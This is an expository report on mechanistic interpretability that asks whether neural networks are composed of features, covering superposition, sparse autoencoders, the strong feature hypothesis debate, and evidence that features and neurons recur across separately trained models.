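# Are neural networks made of features? The evidence from features that recur across models

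## What is a feature, and how are features extracted from a network?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Engineers write the training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. They don't write the rules the trained network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained network produces its outputs. Researchers in this field usually describe the activity inside a network as a sum of *features*. In a language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text, one feature might be "this text is in Arabic script".

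It is an open question whether neural networks are really made of features or whether features are only a convenient way for people to describe them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) raised this question in *Towards Monosemanticity* and took no side, but they thought the recurrence of features in separately trained models suggests that features have some existence beyond any one model. Evaluating that argument requires knowing what a feature is and how researchers find one.

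### Neurons

For each input, a layer of a network produces a list of numbers called its activation. In a language model, the layer produces one list for each token (a word or fragment of a word). Each position in the list corresponds to a neuron. A list of 512 numbers specifies a point in a 512-dimensional space, so researchers treat activations as vectors in an "activation space".

Some neurons respond to a single thing, and researchers call them monosemantic. Image classifiers, for example, contain neurons that respond to curves and little else. Such neurons are rare in language models. The small model that Bricken and colleagues studied has a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*,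 a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a rough idea of the proportions. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, but the explanation accounted for more than half of the variance in the neuron's activity for only 5,203 of them, fewer than 2 per cent.

A polysemantic neuron is a poor unit of explanation. If the neuron above is active, the text may be Korean or a footnote, and the activation value alone is not enough to tell which.

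### Directions and superposition

The usual remedy is to look at combinations of neurons. A direction in activation space is a fixed combination, such as 0.8 of one neuron and 0.6 of another, and an activation can have a large component along a direction even if no single neuron is especially active. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input of a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". One direction seems to represent gender and another royalty.

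The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases. It holds that a concept corresponds to a direction, that the extent of the activation along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and that adding the direction to an activation shifts the model's behaviour correspondingly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, separates a strong version, on which all concepts work like this, from a weak one, on which some do. It finds good support for the weak version and substantial counterexamples to the strong one. On either version, a feature such as "this text is sarcastic" may be a very complicated function of the words, because the hypothesis concerns only how the activation represents the feature.

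A layer with *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another. But if the directions need only be *nearly* at right angles, the number that fits grows exponentially with *n*. A layer could therefore represent far more features than it has neurons, an idea called the superposition hypothesis. The features would interfere somewhat, because when one is active, the others appear slightly active too. If each feature is rare, two are seldom active at once, so the interference does little harm.

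Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to compress a list of artificial features *x* into a shorter list *h* = *Wx* and then recover them as ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often each feature was absent, meaning zero. When all five were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stores more features than it has dimensions, because it cannot filter out the interference between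 them.

In this experiment the researchers had put the features in themselves, so Elhage and colleagues could call superposition the "ground truth" of their model and not just a way of interpreting it. The features of a language model aren't known in advance, so the evidence there is indirect. Researchers observe that neurons are polysemantic, and superposition is one possible explanation. Bricken and colleagues give an example of a polysemantic neuron without superposition. Imagine a network with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features A, B, C and D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for A and B, the network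 always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training reduces the loss, so it favors the polysemantic neuron, although only one neuron is ever active and nothing overlaps. Barez and colleagues accordingly still classify superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose that the hypothesis is right and the features lie along overlapping directions that nobody knows in advance. To recover them, Bricken and colleagues look for a decomposition of every activation **x** in the form

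**x** ≈ **b** + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

Here **b** is a vector that is the same for all inputs. Each **d**ᵢ is a direction of length 1, and the number *f*ᵢ(**x**) is how much of that direction the activation contains. There are more directions than neurons, and for any one input nearly all of the *f*ᵢ should be zero. Neuroscientists and signal engineers have studied the same mathematical problem for decades as sparse coding and dictionary learning, and the set of directions is still called a dictionary.

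A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a dictionary. Its training has three ingredients.

1. An *encoder* computes the coefficients: *f*(**x**) = ReLU(*W*ₑ(**x** − **b**) + **b**ₑ). It subtracts the constant vector, multiplies by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset and sets whatever is negative to zero. Each entry of the result is one *latent* of the autoencoder.
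2. A *decoder* rebuilds the activation as **x̂** = **b** + *W*_d *f*(**x**). The columns of *W*_d are the directions **d**ᵢ.
3. A *loss* tells the training procedure what to improve: ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(**x**). The squared distance punishes bad reconstructions. The sum, known as the L1 penalty, punishes activity in the latents, and the researcher chooses λ to set the balance between the two.

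A two-dimensional example shows why the penalty matters. Take a layer with two neurons and a dictionary of three unit directions 120 degrees apart, one of the arrangements found in the toy models: **d**₁ = (1, 0), **d**₂ = (−½, √3/2) and **d**₃ = (−½, −√3/2). Let **b** be zero. The three directions sum to zero, so adding equal amounts of each doesn't move a point. The point (2, 0) therefore equals 2**d**₁, but also 3**d**₁ + **d**₂ + **d**₃ and infinitely many other combinations. All of these descriptions are exact, so the activation alone can't determine which to use. Requiring few active directions favors 2**d**₁, which uses one direction, over 3**d**₁ + **d**₂ + **d**₃, which uses three. The L1 penalty also favors 2**d**₁, with a penalty of 2λ compared with 5λ.

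An encoder can compute this answer in one step. If the rows of *W*ₑ are the three directions and the offsets are zero, the point (2, 0) produces the numbers 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, and the decoder returns 2**d**₁. The same encoder is less accurate when two latents should both be active. The point **d**₁ + **d**₂ produces ½, ½ and −1, so the encoder picks out the right directions but, because of interference, at half their strength.

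Sparsity is thus the researcher's assumption. If the network had arrived at (2, 0) by combining three features with strengths 3, 1 and 1, the autoencoder would still find only one. One argument for the assumption is that most things a text can be about are absent from most texts. Another is that the problem can't be solved without it, because a long list of numbers can't in general be recovered from a shorter one. In a real application the directions are also unknown, and training has to find them together with the coefficients.

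The directions must have a fixed length. Otherwise, the autoencoder could make **d**₁ ten times longer and its coefficient ten times smaller, which would rebuild the same point with a tenth of the penalty. Even with fixed lengths, the L1 penalty makes coefficients too small, an effect researchers call shrinkage. With λ = 0.4, for example, the total loss for the point (2, 0) is lowest at 1.8**d**₁ rather than 2**d**₁, because closing the remaining gap would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the reconstruction error. Penalizing the number of active latents instead would avoid shrinkage, but that number changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training.

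The TopK variant avoids this difficulty by dropping the penalty. Its encoder computes all the latents, keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher directly chooses how many can be active for each input. Barez and colleagues report that *k* is commonly between 32 and 150. Another variant, Batch TopK, applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs rather than to each input, while JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero when it falls below that threshold.

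Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activations from the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and most of the detailed analysis concerns one with 4,096. The researchers chose autoencoders over more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms partly because they worried that a more powerful algorithm might find structure in the activations that the model itself can't read. They saw less risk of this with an autoencoder because it is built much like a layer of the model. Training doesn't use what the model does next with the activations, so a latent's effect on the model's output can serve as an independent test. For the same reason, nothing in the procedure guarantees that the model uses the directions found.

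### What the word "feature" refers to

So far this report has used "feature" both for a fact about a text and for something inside a network, and the literature is also inconsistent. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list four things that interpretability researchers call features: single neurons, directions, elements of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and nodes in a circuit, which is a part of the network's computation that contributes to some behaviour. They prefer a purely geometric definition, under which any subspace counts as a feature, whether or not it is meaningful to people. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), by contrast, defines a feature as a human-interpretable property of the *input* that the activations encode. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, add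 a much stronger condition, that features are the fundamental units of representation and cannot be disentangled into anything simpler.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that features are hard to define and considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but then "cat plus car" would qualify as much as "cat" does. The second requires that humans understand the feature, but a network that predicts the shapes of proteins may rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has noticed. They tentatively settled on the third, which defines a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. The word "reliably" also makes recurrence part of the definition, so someone who adopts it can hardly present recurrence as a discovery about features, although whether any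 such features exist would still have to be discovered.

The number of features in a network depends on how "feature" is defined. *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the Alignment Forum, imagines a network that sorts pictures of red and blue eggs and cubes. One layer represents colour and shape, and the next uses both to name the object. If features are the variables of the computation, the first layer has two. If they are salient properties of the input that the layer represents, it has four, because it has a direction for red eggs, another for blue cubes, and so on. The term "monosemantic" also has several definitions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes five criteria in current use: a unit may fire on a coherent set of inputs, detect one concept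 reliably, have a short description, play a single causal role, or resist division into smaller parts. A unit can meet some of these criteria and fail others. The paper treats only the last two as part of what monosemanticity is, and applies the last only relative to a chosen level of detail.

A distinction from the philosophy of mind, which Iwan Williams brought to interpretability in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), clears up much of the confusion. A representation has a *vehicle*, the internal state that does the representing, and a *content*, what that state stands for. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Williams found that leading papers use "feature" for both. An influential 2020 article by Chris Olah and colleagues states that features "are connected by weights", which can only be true of vehicles, but elsewhere describes neurons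 that recognise "dog related features", which are properties of dogs and therefore contents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the two senses go with different research questions: which properties of the world a model represents, and whether it represents them with single neurons, directions or something else. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) makes the distinction in its notation, using separate symbols for a feature's direction and strength and treating the feature itself as a pattern in the input.

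From here on, *feature* means the content that a network may represent, either a property of the input or a variable of the computation. A *direction* is a candidate for what carries that content in the network. A *latent* is one unit of a sparse autoencoder, and it may or may not correspond to a feature of the model. Bricken and colleagues, like most of the literature, call latents "features" too, so it is easy to move from "the autoencoder has learned a unit for Arabic script" to "the model contains the feature Arabic script" without noticing that the second claim needs an argument. Two separately trained networks share no neurons, and the coordinates of a direction in one have no fixed meaning in the other, so a claim that the same feature occurs in both is primarily a claim about the content they represent.

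## What would it mean for a model to be composed of features?

Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are "in some fundamental sense composed of features" or whether features are a "convenient post-hoc description", and left the question open. They pointed to universality, the recurrence of the same features in separately trained models, as evidence. Later in the paper they wrote more cautiously that universality could be significant evidence that the features are "real" (their quotation marks), or at least reproducible.

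They could leave the question open because none of their intended uses for a dictionary depended on the answer. They set three conditions for a useful dictionary. A person must be able to describe the inputs that activate each latent, and the description must hold on varied data, including artificial examples made to test it. Each latent's effect on later layers must make sense and agree with that description. Finally, the latents together must account for a significant part of what the layer contributes to the model's predictions. With such a dictionary, a researcher can watch for a latent while the model runs, turn it up or down to change the model's behaviour, or design an input that activates it. A second dictionary that divided the same activations differently could meet the same conditions.

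Other plans do depend on the answer. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, cite the hope of listing every feature in a model to check, for example, that it will never lie. A complete list would leave nothing out if the model is composed of features. But if the list is one convenient description among several, the model could still lie even if a researcher found nothing about lying in the whole list.

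### Strong, weak and pragmatic views

The most ambitious view is that a model's whole computation consists of interpretable features, each with its own direction. Lewis Smith named this the strong feature hypothesis in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He wasn't sure how many researchers would defend it if someone spelled it out, but he thought that much of their work assumed it. One of his examples came from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), in which Chris Olah compared dictionary learning to a telescope that shows only the brightest stars. A dictionary of 13 million latents included some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, and concluded that at least a hundred times as many features remained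 to be found.

On the weak view, only some important variables have directions, and the rest of the computation may work in other ways. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal among the properties for which researchers have found a single direction, and interventions along those directions change the corresponding behaviour. There is reason to expect such directions, because much of a network's computation consists of multiplying vectors by weights and adding the results, and these operations handle directions easily. The same paper calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for language models, but its version of that claim is demanding, requiring all features to have linear, universal, scalable and disentangled directions.

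More successes of the same kind would add little support for the strong view. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that showing one feature has a direction doesn't justify claiming that another does. Many confirmed cases could still support a generalisation if they were a fair sample, but researchers mostly test properties they can already name, and those may be the most likely to have a tidy representation.

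Paulo and Belrose take a pragmatic view. They found that autoencoders trained on the same activations can produce substantially different lists of features, and concluded that a list is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than an inventory of what the model truly uses. Williams and colleagues reach a similar position from the philosophy of science. They criticise the search for a "One True Decomposition" and compare networks with living things, which biologists study as organisms, organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to explain. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition of a network by how well it supports prediction, causal understanding and intervention. The parts can still be real, just as cells are real even though they are made of molecules. The pragmatic view is compatible with the weak one, because a model may well use one direction when it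 refuses a request even if no single list covers everything else it does.

### Can a useful description be real?

A description that people find convenient can also pick out something real, so the two options in the 2023 question, "composed of features" and "post-hoc description", need not exclude each other. Philosophers have had a similar argument about beliefs. Nobody expects to find one neuron for the belief that it is raining, but attributing that belief to people lets us predict that they will take umbrellas. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed a test based on compression. A picture made of black and white dots can always be described by listing the colour of every dot, but if each of its ten lines alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, one sentence is enough. For Dennett, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full list, whether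 or not anyone has thought of that description. The description may leave some dots unexplained, as noise.

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on the state of their neighbours. One arrangement of five cells, the glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. The rules apply only to cells, but someone who knows about gliders can predict where one will be without working out the state of every cell, so gliders are real by Dennett's standard. But the grid is composed of cells, not gliders, so a pattern can be real without being what the system is made of.

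The same test applies to a dictionary. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons and we record each neuron's value with 8 bits. An activation then takes 4,096 bits. With a dictionary of 4,096 latents, ten of them active, we need 12 bits to identify each active latent and 8 to record its strength, or 200 bits in all. The dictionary itself takes about 17 million bits, which is negligible when spread over 8 billion activations. But the reconstruction is only approximate. An exact description must also record the errors, so the saving depends on how large they are and how much of them we are willing to treat as noise. Bricken and colleagues looked for a measure of success, including one based on information, and reported that they had found nothing satisfactory.

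Dennett's standard also allows several correct answers. Two people may find different patterns in the same data, one with a short description that leaves a lot of noise and the other with a longer description that leaves less, and there may be no further fact that makes one of them right. If so, latents could be real patterns even though no list of them is the only correct one. This middle position is consistent, but its standard is easy to meet. A dictionary might compress a model's activations mostly because the texts that produced them are full of regularities. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), which defends a realism like Dennett's about linguistic structure in people and language models, records a related objection from Nefdt and Ladyman, who question whether the patterns are in the language or in the head. Compression alone can't answer that question. Philosophers have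 tried to make the standard more exact. Manolo Martínez and a co-author, for instance, derive one from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one set of data when given another.

### Smith's argument against the strong hypothesis

Smith begins by separating three assumptions that researchers often make together.

1. The linear representation hypothesis is true. Smith's weak form covers some or many of the variables in a computation, and his strong form all or nearly all of them.
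2. Networks hold these variables in superposition.
3. Each direction has a single meaning, which a person can understand in isolation. Smith calls this the monosemanticity assumption.

If the strong form of linear representation and the monosemanticity assumption are both true, a large enough catalogue of latents is a complete description of the model. But either could be true without the other. A network might compute entirely with directions, many of which people can't interpret, or it might represent intelligible features in a format more complicated than directions. One commenter on the essay thought that current techniques couldn't distinguish the first case from one where strong linear representation is false, and Smith agreed that it is hard to design an experiment that tests linear representation by itself.

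Smith accepts superposition and weak linear representation but objects to the other two assumptions. In a later comment he qualified his acceptance of weak linear representation, because uncontroversial examples show only that some variables have directions, not that many do. With superposition, a model has enough room for the features that the strong hypothesis requires. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) shows that this room still grows exponentially even if a linear function must be able to recover each feature.

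He doubts that "a single meaning" is a clear idea. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and if "greyhound" is simple as well, it is unclear which of the two should have its own direction. Meaning also seems to depend on use. When Smith studied how the small open Pythia models handle relative clauses, he found latents that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural, but many of them seemed to have a narrower role on the texts that activated them most. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) considers a philosophical version of the issue, namely whether the discovery of separate, interpretable features counts against holism, the view that the meaning of any part depends on its place in the whole.

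Many programs use a loop counter, a variable that records how often a step has been repeated. The counter serves a definite purpose, but its value corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A network could represent such a variable as a direction, and researchers who explain latents by looking at the texts that activate them would probably fail to recognise it. Smith mentions a latent for the *n*th item in a list, but this is only an apparent exception, because the items it counts are in the text.

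A defender can reply that each layer of a language model runs once for each token, so an ordinary loop counter would have little use. If the counter had the same value at a given layer for every text, the autoencoder would absorb it into the constant vector **b**. If its value varied, it would have to vary with the text, because the text determines everything the layer computes. The counter could then be described in terms of the input, though the description might be too long to be useful. In that case, Smith is right that only someone who knows the procedure can make sense of the variable.

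A better reply is to stop requiring that a feature have a meaning in the input. Bricken and colleagues already required that a latent's effects make sense, and in their one-layer model they could interpret every latent both as a response to the text and as an action on the next token. A loop counter can also meet both criteria that *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* treats as essential, which are having a single causal role and resisting further division. The example is therefore evidence against a common way of labelling latents, but much weaker evidence against the claim that a model is composed of features, if features can include variables of the computation.

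The chess program AlphaZero combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. Smith imagines that it prefers move A to move B because a search 200 moves deep led to better positions after A. A researcher might be able to find some facts about the position in the network, but the reason for preferring A lies in the search as a whole, and no single state has to contain it. Some variable presumably holds the choice once the search ends, but it doesn't hold the reasons for it.

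This example is limited evidence about networks, because people wrote AlphaZero's search procedure and it runs outside the network. Smith himself would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, and he offers the example as clear proof that such computation is possible. One could also reply that the network evaluates every position the search reaches, and that each evaluation may consist of features even though none of them is the reason for A. The network could then still be composed of features, but a catalogue of everything it can represent about a chess position wouldn't explain the move, because one would also need to know which positions the search visited and how it combined the results.

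*Tacit representation.* Smith's most general argument comes from another essay by Dennett, "Styles of Mental Representation", which attacks the assumption that a system can compute with something only if some state explicitly stands for it, as a spreadsheet cell stands for a number. A chess player might look up an explicit rule that knights move in an L-shape, but something must then apply the rule, and if applying it takes another rule, the explanation never ends. At some point the system must behave correctly without consulting a rule. Its knowledge is then tacit, meaning that it lies in how the whole system is disposed to act and no separate part stands for it. Smith compares this to animals whose many separate behaviours together serve to spread their genes, although nothing in the animal represents that goal.

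Olah estimates the missing features by assuming that Claude must have a direction for anything it can answer questions about. If some of a model's knowledge is tacit, that assumption is unreliable. There may then be no latent for a particular coffee shop, however large the dictionary.

A natural reply is that the regress threatens only the view that features are the whole explanation. Interpretability researchers also study circuits, in which some features activate others through the weights. If directions for single letters activate a direction for Arabic script, and those letter directions respond to particular tokens, we can explain the Arabic direction without assuming that it understands Arabic. A regress is harmless when every step is simpler than the one before and the last is only arithmetic. Smith anticipates part of this reply and suggests that circuits may come first, with features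 sometimes only a residue of them. In a later review of his essay, he judged the regress "likely always fatal" to any version of the strong hypothesis that includes monosemanticity. That seems too harsh on a version that also includes circuits, but fair to the idea that a catalogue of features could explain a model by itself, because the catalogue omits the connections that account for part of what the model can do.

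### Have defenders of features answered?

No defender of the feature programme seems to have published a point-by-point answer to Smith. The closest came out just before his essay, in the July 2024 notes from Anthropic, where Olah responded to work by Engels and colleagues on features that occupy several dimensions. If a model represented "midnight on Tuesday" as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, the days of the week might form one continuous feature rather than seven separate ones. Olah concluded that the earlier definition of a linear representation had combined two claims. The first is that each feature is one-dimensional. The second, which in his view is the only one that matters deeply, is that features behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and that a stronger presence of a feature is a longer vector in the same direction.

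Smith cites the same work by Engels and colleagues as evidence against independent one-dimensional features, and he regards retreating to a vaguer definition as a common way of rescuing the hypothesis. Olah's revision isn't quite vague, since addition and scaling are exact conditions that a network could fail to meet. But under this revision, every point in a continuous feature gives a direction and none is privileged, so, as Olah acknowledged, counting each direction as a feature would give infinitely many. There could then be no unique list of directions, although there might still be a unique list of continuous features. Olah also wrote that imperfect theories can be productive, which is closer to the pragmatic view than to the strong one.

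The two camps have since diverged. In July 2025, Olah recast one of his group's older papers in "the language of features" (Anthropic, *Circuits Updates*, 2025). Smith's team posted negative results for sparse autoencoders and gave the research lower priority. In his review, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong", and that the outlook he now calls "SAE realism" had lost much of its influence. He added that people still find autoencoders valuable for exploration, but as an approximation rather than a search for a model's true variables. He considers it more defensible to claim that directions are a network's main internal format, whatever they mean, but he is sceptical of that version of the hypothesis too.

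### What "composed of features" predicts

If models are composed of features, we should expect four things that we wouldn't expect if features were only a convenient description: the same features recur across models, there is only one correct list of them, models use them to compute their outputs, and they account for everything a model computes. Some of these could be true without the others.

If neural networks are composed of features, networks trained separately on similar data should learn many of the same ones. This prediction also assumes that similar training leads to similar solutions, because a network could consist of features that no other network shares. The prediction would be weakened if the closest counterparts in two models matched no better than chance, or no better than the models' neurons do. To test it, researchers must also agree on what makes two representations the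 same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ on this point, so two studies can use the same name for different claims.

If a model is composed of features, there should also be a single correct list of them. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary could be unlimited in size, and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set. Smith likewise thinks that stronger versions of the hypothesis predict a "ground truth" set on which good enough autoencoders should converge, perhaps with a visible jump in the results when the settings are right. In 2024 he knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. If the lists kept diverging as autoencoders improved, that would count against there being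 a single correct one. Divergence between today's autoencoders is weaker evidence, because the method may be at fault. One way to check is to try the method on networks whose features the researchers put in themselves.

If features are the parts of a computation, later layers must use them. An activation could be a sum of feature directions without later layers using those features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* distinguishes being such a sum from linear accessibility, the requirement that a linear function can read each feature back out, and proves that the two differ in how many features a layer can hold. We would have evidence that later layers don't use a feature if changing its latent had no effect on the output, had an effect unrelated to the latent's supposed meaning, or had the same effect as changing an arbitrary direction by the same amount.

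Completeness means that the features leave out nothing important. In the picture Smith traces to the toy models, whatever the feature directions fail to explain should act like noise. One piece of evidence against completeness would be a reconstruction error that harmed the model's predictions far more than random noise of the same size and didn't shrink towards zero as dictionaries grew. Another would be a useful mechanism that nobody can describe as an operation on features. But a good reconstruction doesn't establish completeness. Smith cites an observation by Leo Gao, then a researcher at OpenAI, that a sufficiently large autoencoder could simply learn one latent for each data point. Smith compares this to the number system of Funes, a Borges character who remembers everything and gives every number its own name. Such an autoencoder would perfectly reconstruct the data it had memorised,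 but researchers would learn nothing from it about how the model handles new text.

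## Do networks that differ only in their random seed learn the same features?

The random seed sets a neural network's initial weights. Training the same architecture on the same data with different seeds usually produces networks that perform almost equally well but have different weights. If features recur across models at all, they should recur across these networks, because only the seed differs.

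### From "convergent learning" to universality

Researchers asked this question about image classifiers before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of a classifier from different random weights, and each classified between 58.6 and 58.9 per cent of the test photographs correctly. For each neuron in one network, they found the neuron in the same layer of another network whose activity correlated with it most closely. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. The networks seemed to share a core set of features, while other features appeared in only one network.

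Some matches became much worse when each neuron could have only one partner. Li and colleagues suggested that one network might represent human faces with six neurons and another with five, leaving the sixth without a counterpart. Both sets could span the same subspace, so that combining the neurons in either set would give the same activations. The researchers concluded that separately trained networks share such subspaces but not the individual neurons that span them. They also asked whether one network's whole activation space might be a rotated copy of another's.

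In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made the general claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They had found curve-detecting neurons in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully. They called this claim, now known as the universality hypothesis, deliberately speculative and listed it third, after claims about features and circuits. They compared their list with three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

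### Two transformers and two dictionaries

These early comparisons mostly matched neurons, which are poor units to compare if features correspond to combinations of neurons. Bricken and colleagues therefore compared autoencoder latents. They trained two copies of their one-layer language model on the same data with different seeds, then trained an autoencoder with 4,096 latents on each. For each latent from the first model, they found the latent from the second with the highest activation correlation over about 41 million tokens. This measure compares only when latents are active and how strongly, so the models don't need to share neurons or coordinates.

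The median correlation between a latent and its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The four latents the researchers studied most closely all had good matches: 0.91 for Arabic script, 0.92 for DNA sequences, 0.92 for Hebrew and 0.85 for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A base64 latent appeared so consistently that the researchers used its presence to check whether an autoencoder was working. But the researchers had picked these four latents because they were easy to analyse, so the median is a better guide to the typical latent.

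A correlation of 0.72 is substantial but far from perfect. At that level, a linear prediction from one latent accounts for about half of the variance in the other (0.72² ≈ 0.52), and half of the latents had worse matches. Bricken and colleagues suggested that a poorly matched latent might reflect a real difference between the models, or that the two dictionaries might have split the same broad feature in different ways.

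The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed several things at once. The models had different seeds, and the autoencoders had different random starting weights and were trained on activations from different tokens. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders can learn different features even when trained on the same model, so 0.72 may understate how similar the models are. The comparison with neurons is also biased, because each latent had 4,096 candidates for its best match and each neuron had only 512. This difference could explain some of the gap between 0.72 and 0.46.

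### Do matching latents have matching effects?

Two latents might be active on the same texts and still affect the model's output differently. This is fairly easy to check in a one-layer model. Multiplying a latent's direction by the weights that come after it gives one number for each token in the vocabulary, which is approximately how much the latent raises or lowers the model's score for that token coming next. If two latents are the same feature, we might expect these output weights to agree as well.

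For the Arabic pair, the activations correlated at 0.91 but the output weights at only 0.23. In both models, the tokens used to write Arabic had clearly higher weights than the rest, but the models hardly agreed on the weights for other tokens. Bricken and colleagues attributed those weights to interference between overlapping directions, which gives the latent small side effects on unrelated tokens. These side effects differ between the models because the overlaps differ.

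A more striking pair of latents responds to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* that appears in citation codes such as "@pone.0082392". Both predict the full stop that comes next. Their activations correlated at 0.98, but their output weights were negatively correlated. The full stop was the only token with a large weight in both models.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 50,000 tokens, and both latents give the full stop a weight of 5 and every other token a random weight with a standard deviation of 0.5. The full stop adds 5²/50,000 = 0.0005 to the covariance of the two lists of weights. Each list has a variance of about 0.25, so the full stop adds only 0.002 to the correlation, even though it is the only effect that matters. A slight negative relationship among the other 49,999 weights is enough to make the total correlation negative.

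Bricken and colleagues therefore looked for a measure that would give more weight to effects that matter. For each token *t* in a text, they multiplied the latent's activity by its output weight for the token that actually came next:

attribution of latent *i* at *t* = *f*ᵢ(*t*) × *v*ᵢ(next token)

Here *f*ᵢ(*t*) is the latent's activity and *v*ᵢ is its list of output weights. For the journal pair, the next token is usually a full stop, so the thousands of interference weights have little effect. The researchers defined attribution similarity as the correlation between two latents' attributions, and found that it closely tracked activation similarity. They concluded that in a one-layer model, activation correlation is a good proxy for agreement in both activity and effect.

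This is good evidence that matched latents help to predict the same tokens, but weaker evidence that they have the same effects overall, because the measure leaves out a latent's influence on the tokens that didn't come next. The two similarities also aren't independent, since activity is a factor in attribution. A more direct test would be to remove each latent in turn and record how every prediction changes, but the researchers considered this too computationally demanding. The interference account would also gain support if setting the small output weights to zero didn't make predictions worse.

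### How many single neurons recur?

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied how often a feature recurs as a single neuron. They used two sizes of GPT-2, with five seeds of each. For every neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation between its activity over 100 million tokens and that of any neuron in each of the other four models of the same size.

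The researchers also needed a baseline, since neurons in two models might correlate just because both layers represent similar information, even if different combinations of neurons carry it. So they randomly mixed the neurons in each comparison layer, which approximately rotates its activation space, and searched the mixed units for a best match too. A neuron's excess correlation is its best match among real neurons minus its best match among mixed units, averaged over the four models. For example, a neuron with a best real match of 0.8 and a best mixed match of 0.35 has an excess of 0.45. The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, but acknowledged that no threshold is principled.

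By this standard, only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 per cent) in the medium-sized GPT-2 were universal. The proportion was 4.16 per cent in the small GPT-2 and 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160M, a model from another open family. Neurons with a close match in one model generally had a close match in the others.

Most of the universal neurons had clear interpretations. Many responded to a particular word or word fragment. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responded to the letter itself and, less strongly, to tokens beginning with it. Others tracked the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical property such as negation, or a topic such as places in Canada. The universal neurons were usually inactive but occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that each respond to a single thing.

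The five medium-sized models also shared some broader patterns, even though most of their neurons had no close counterpart in the other models. In all five, neurons that raise the scores of a group of related tokens, such as years, became more common after about the middle layer. In the last layers, many more neurons lowered such scores instead.

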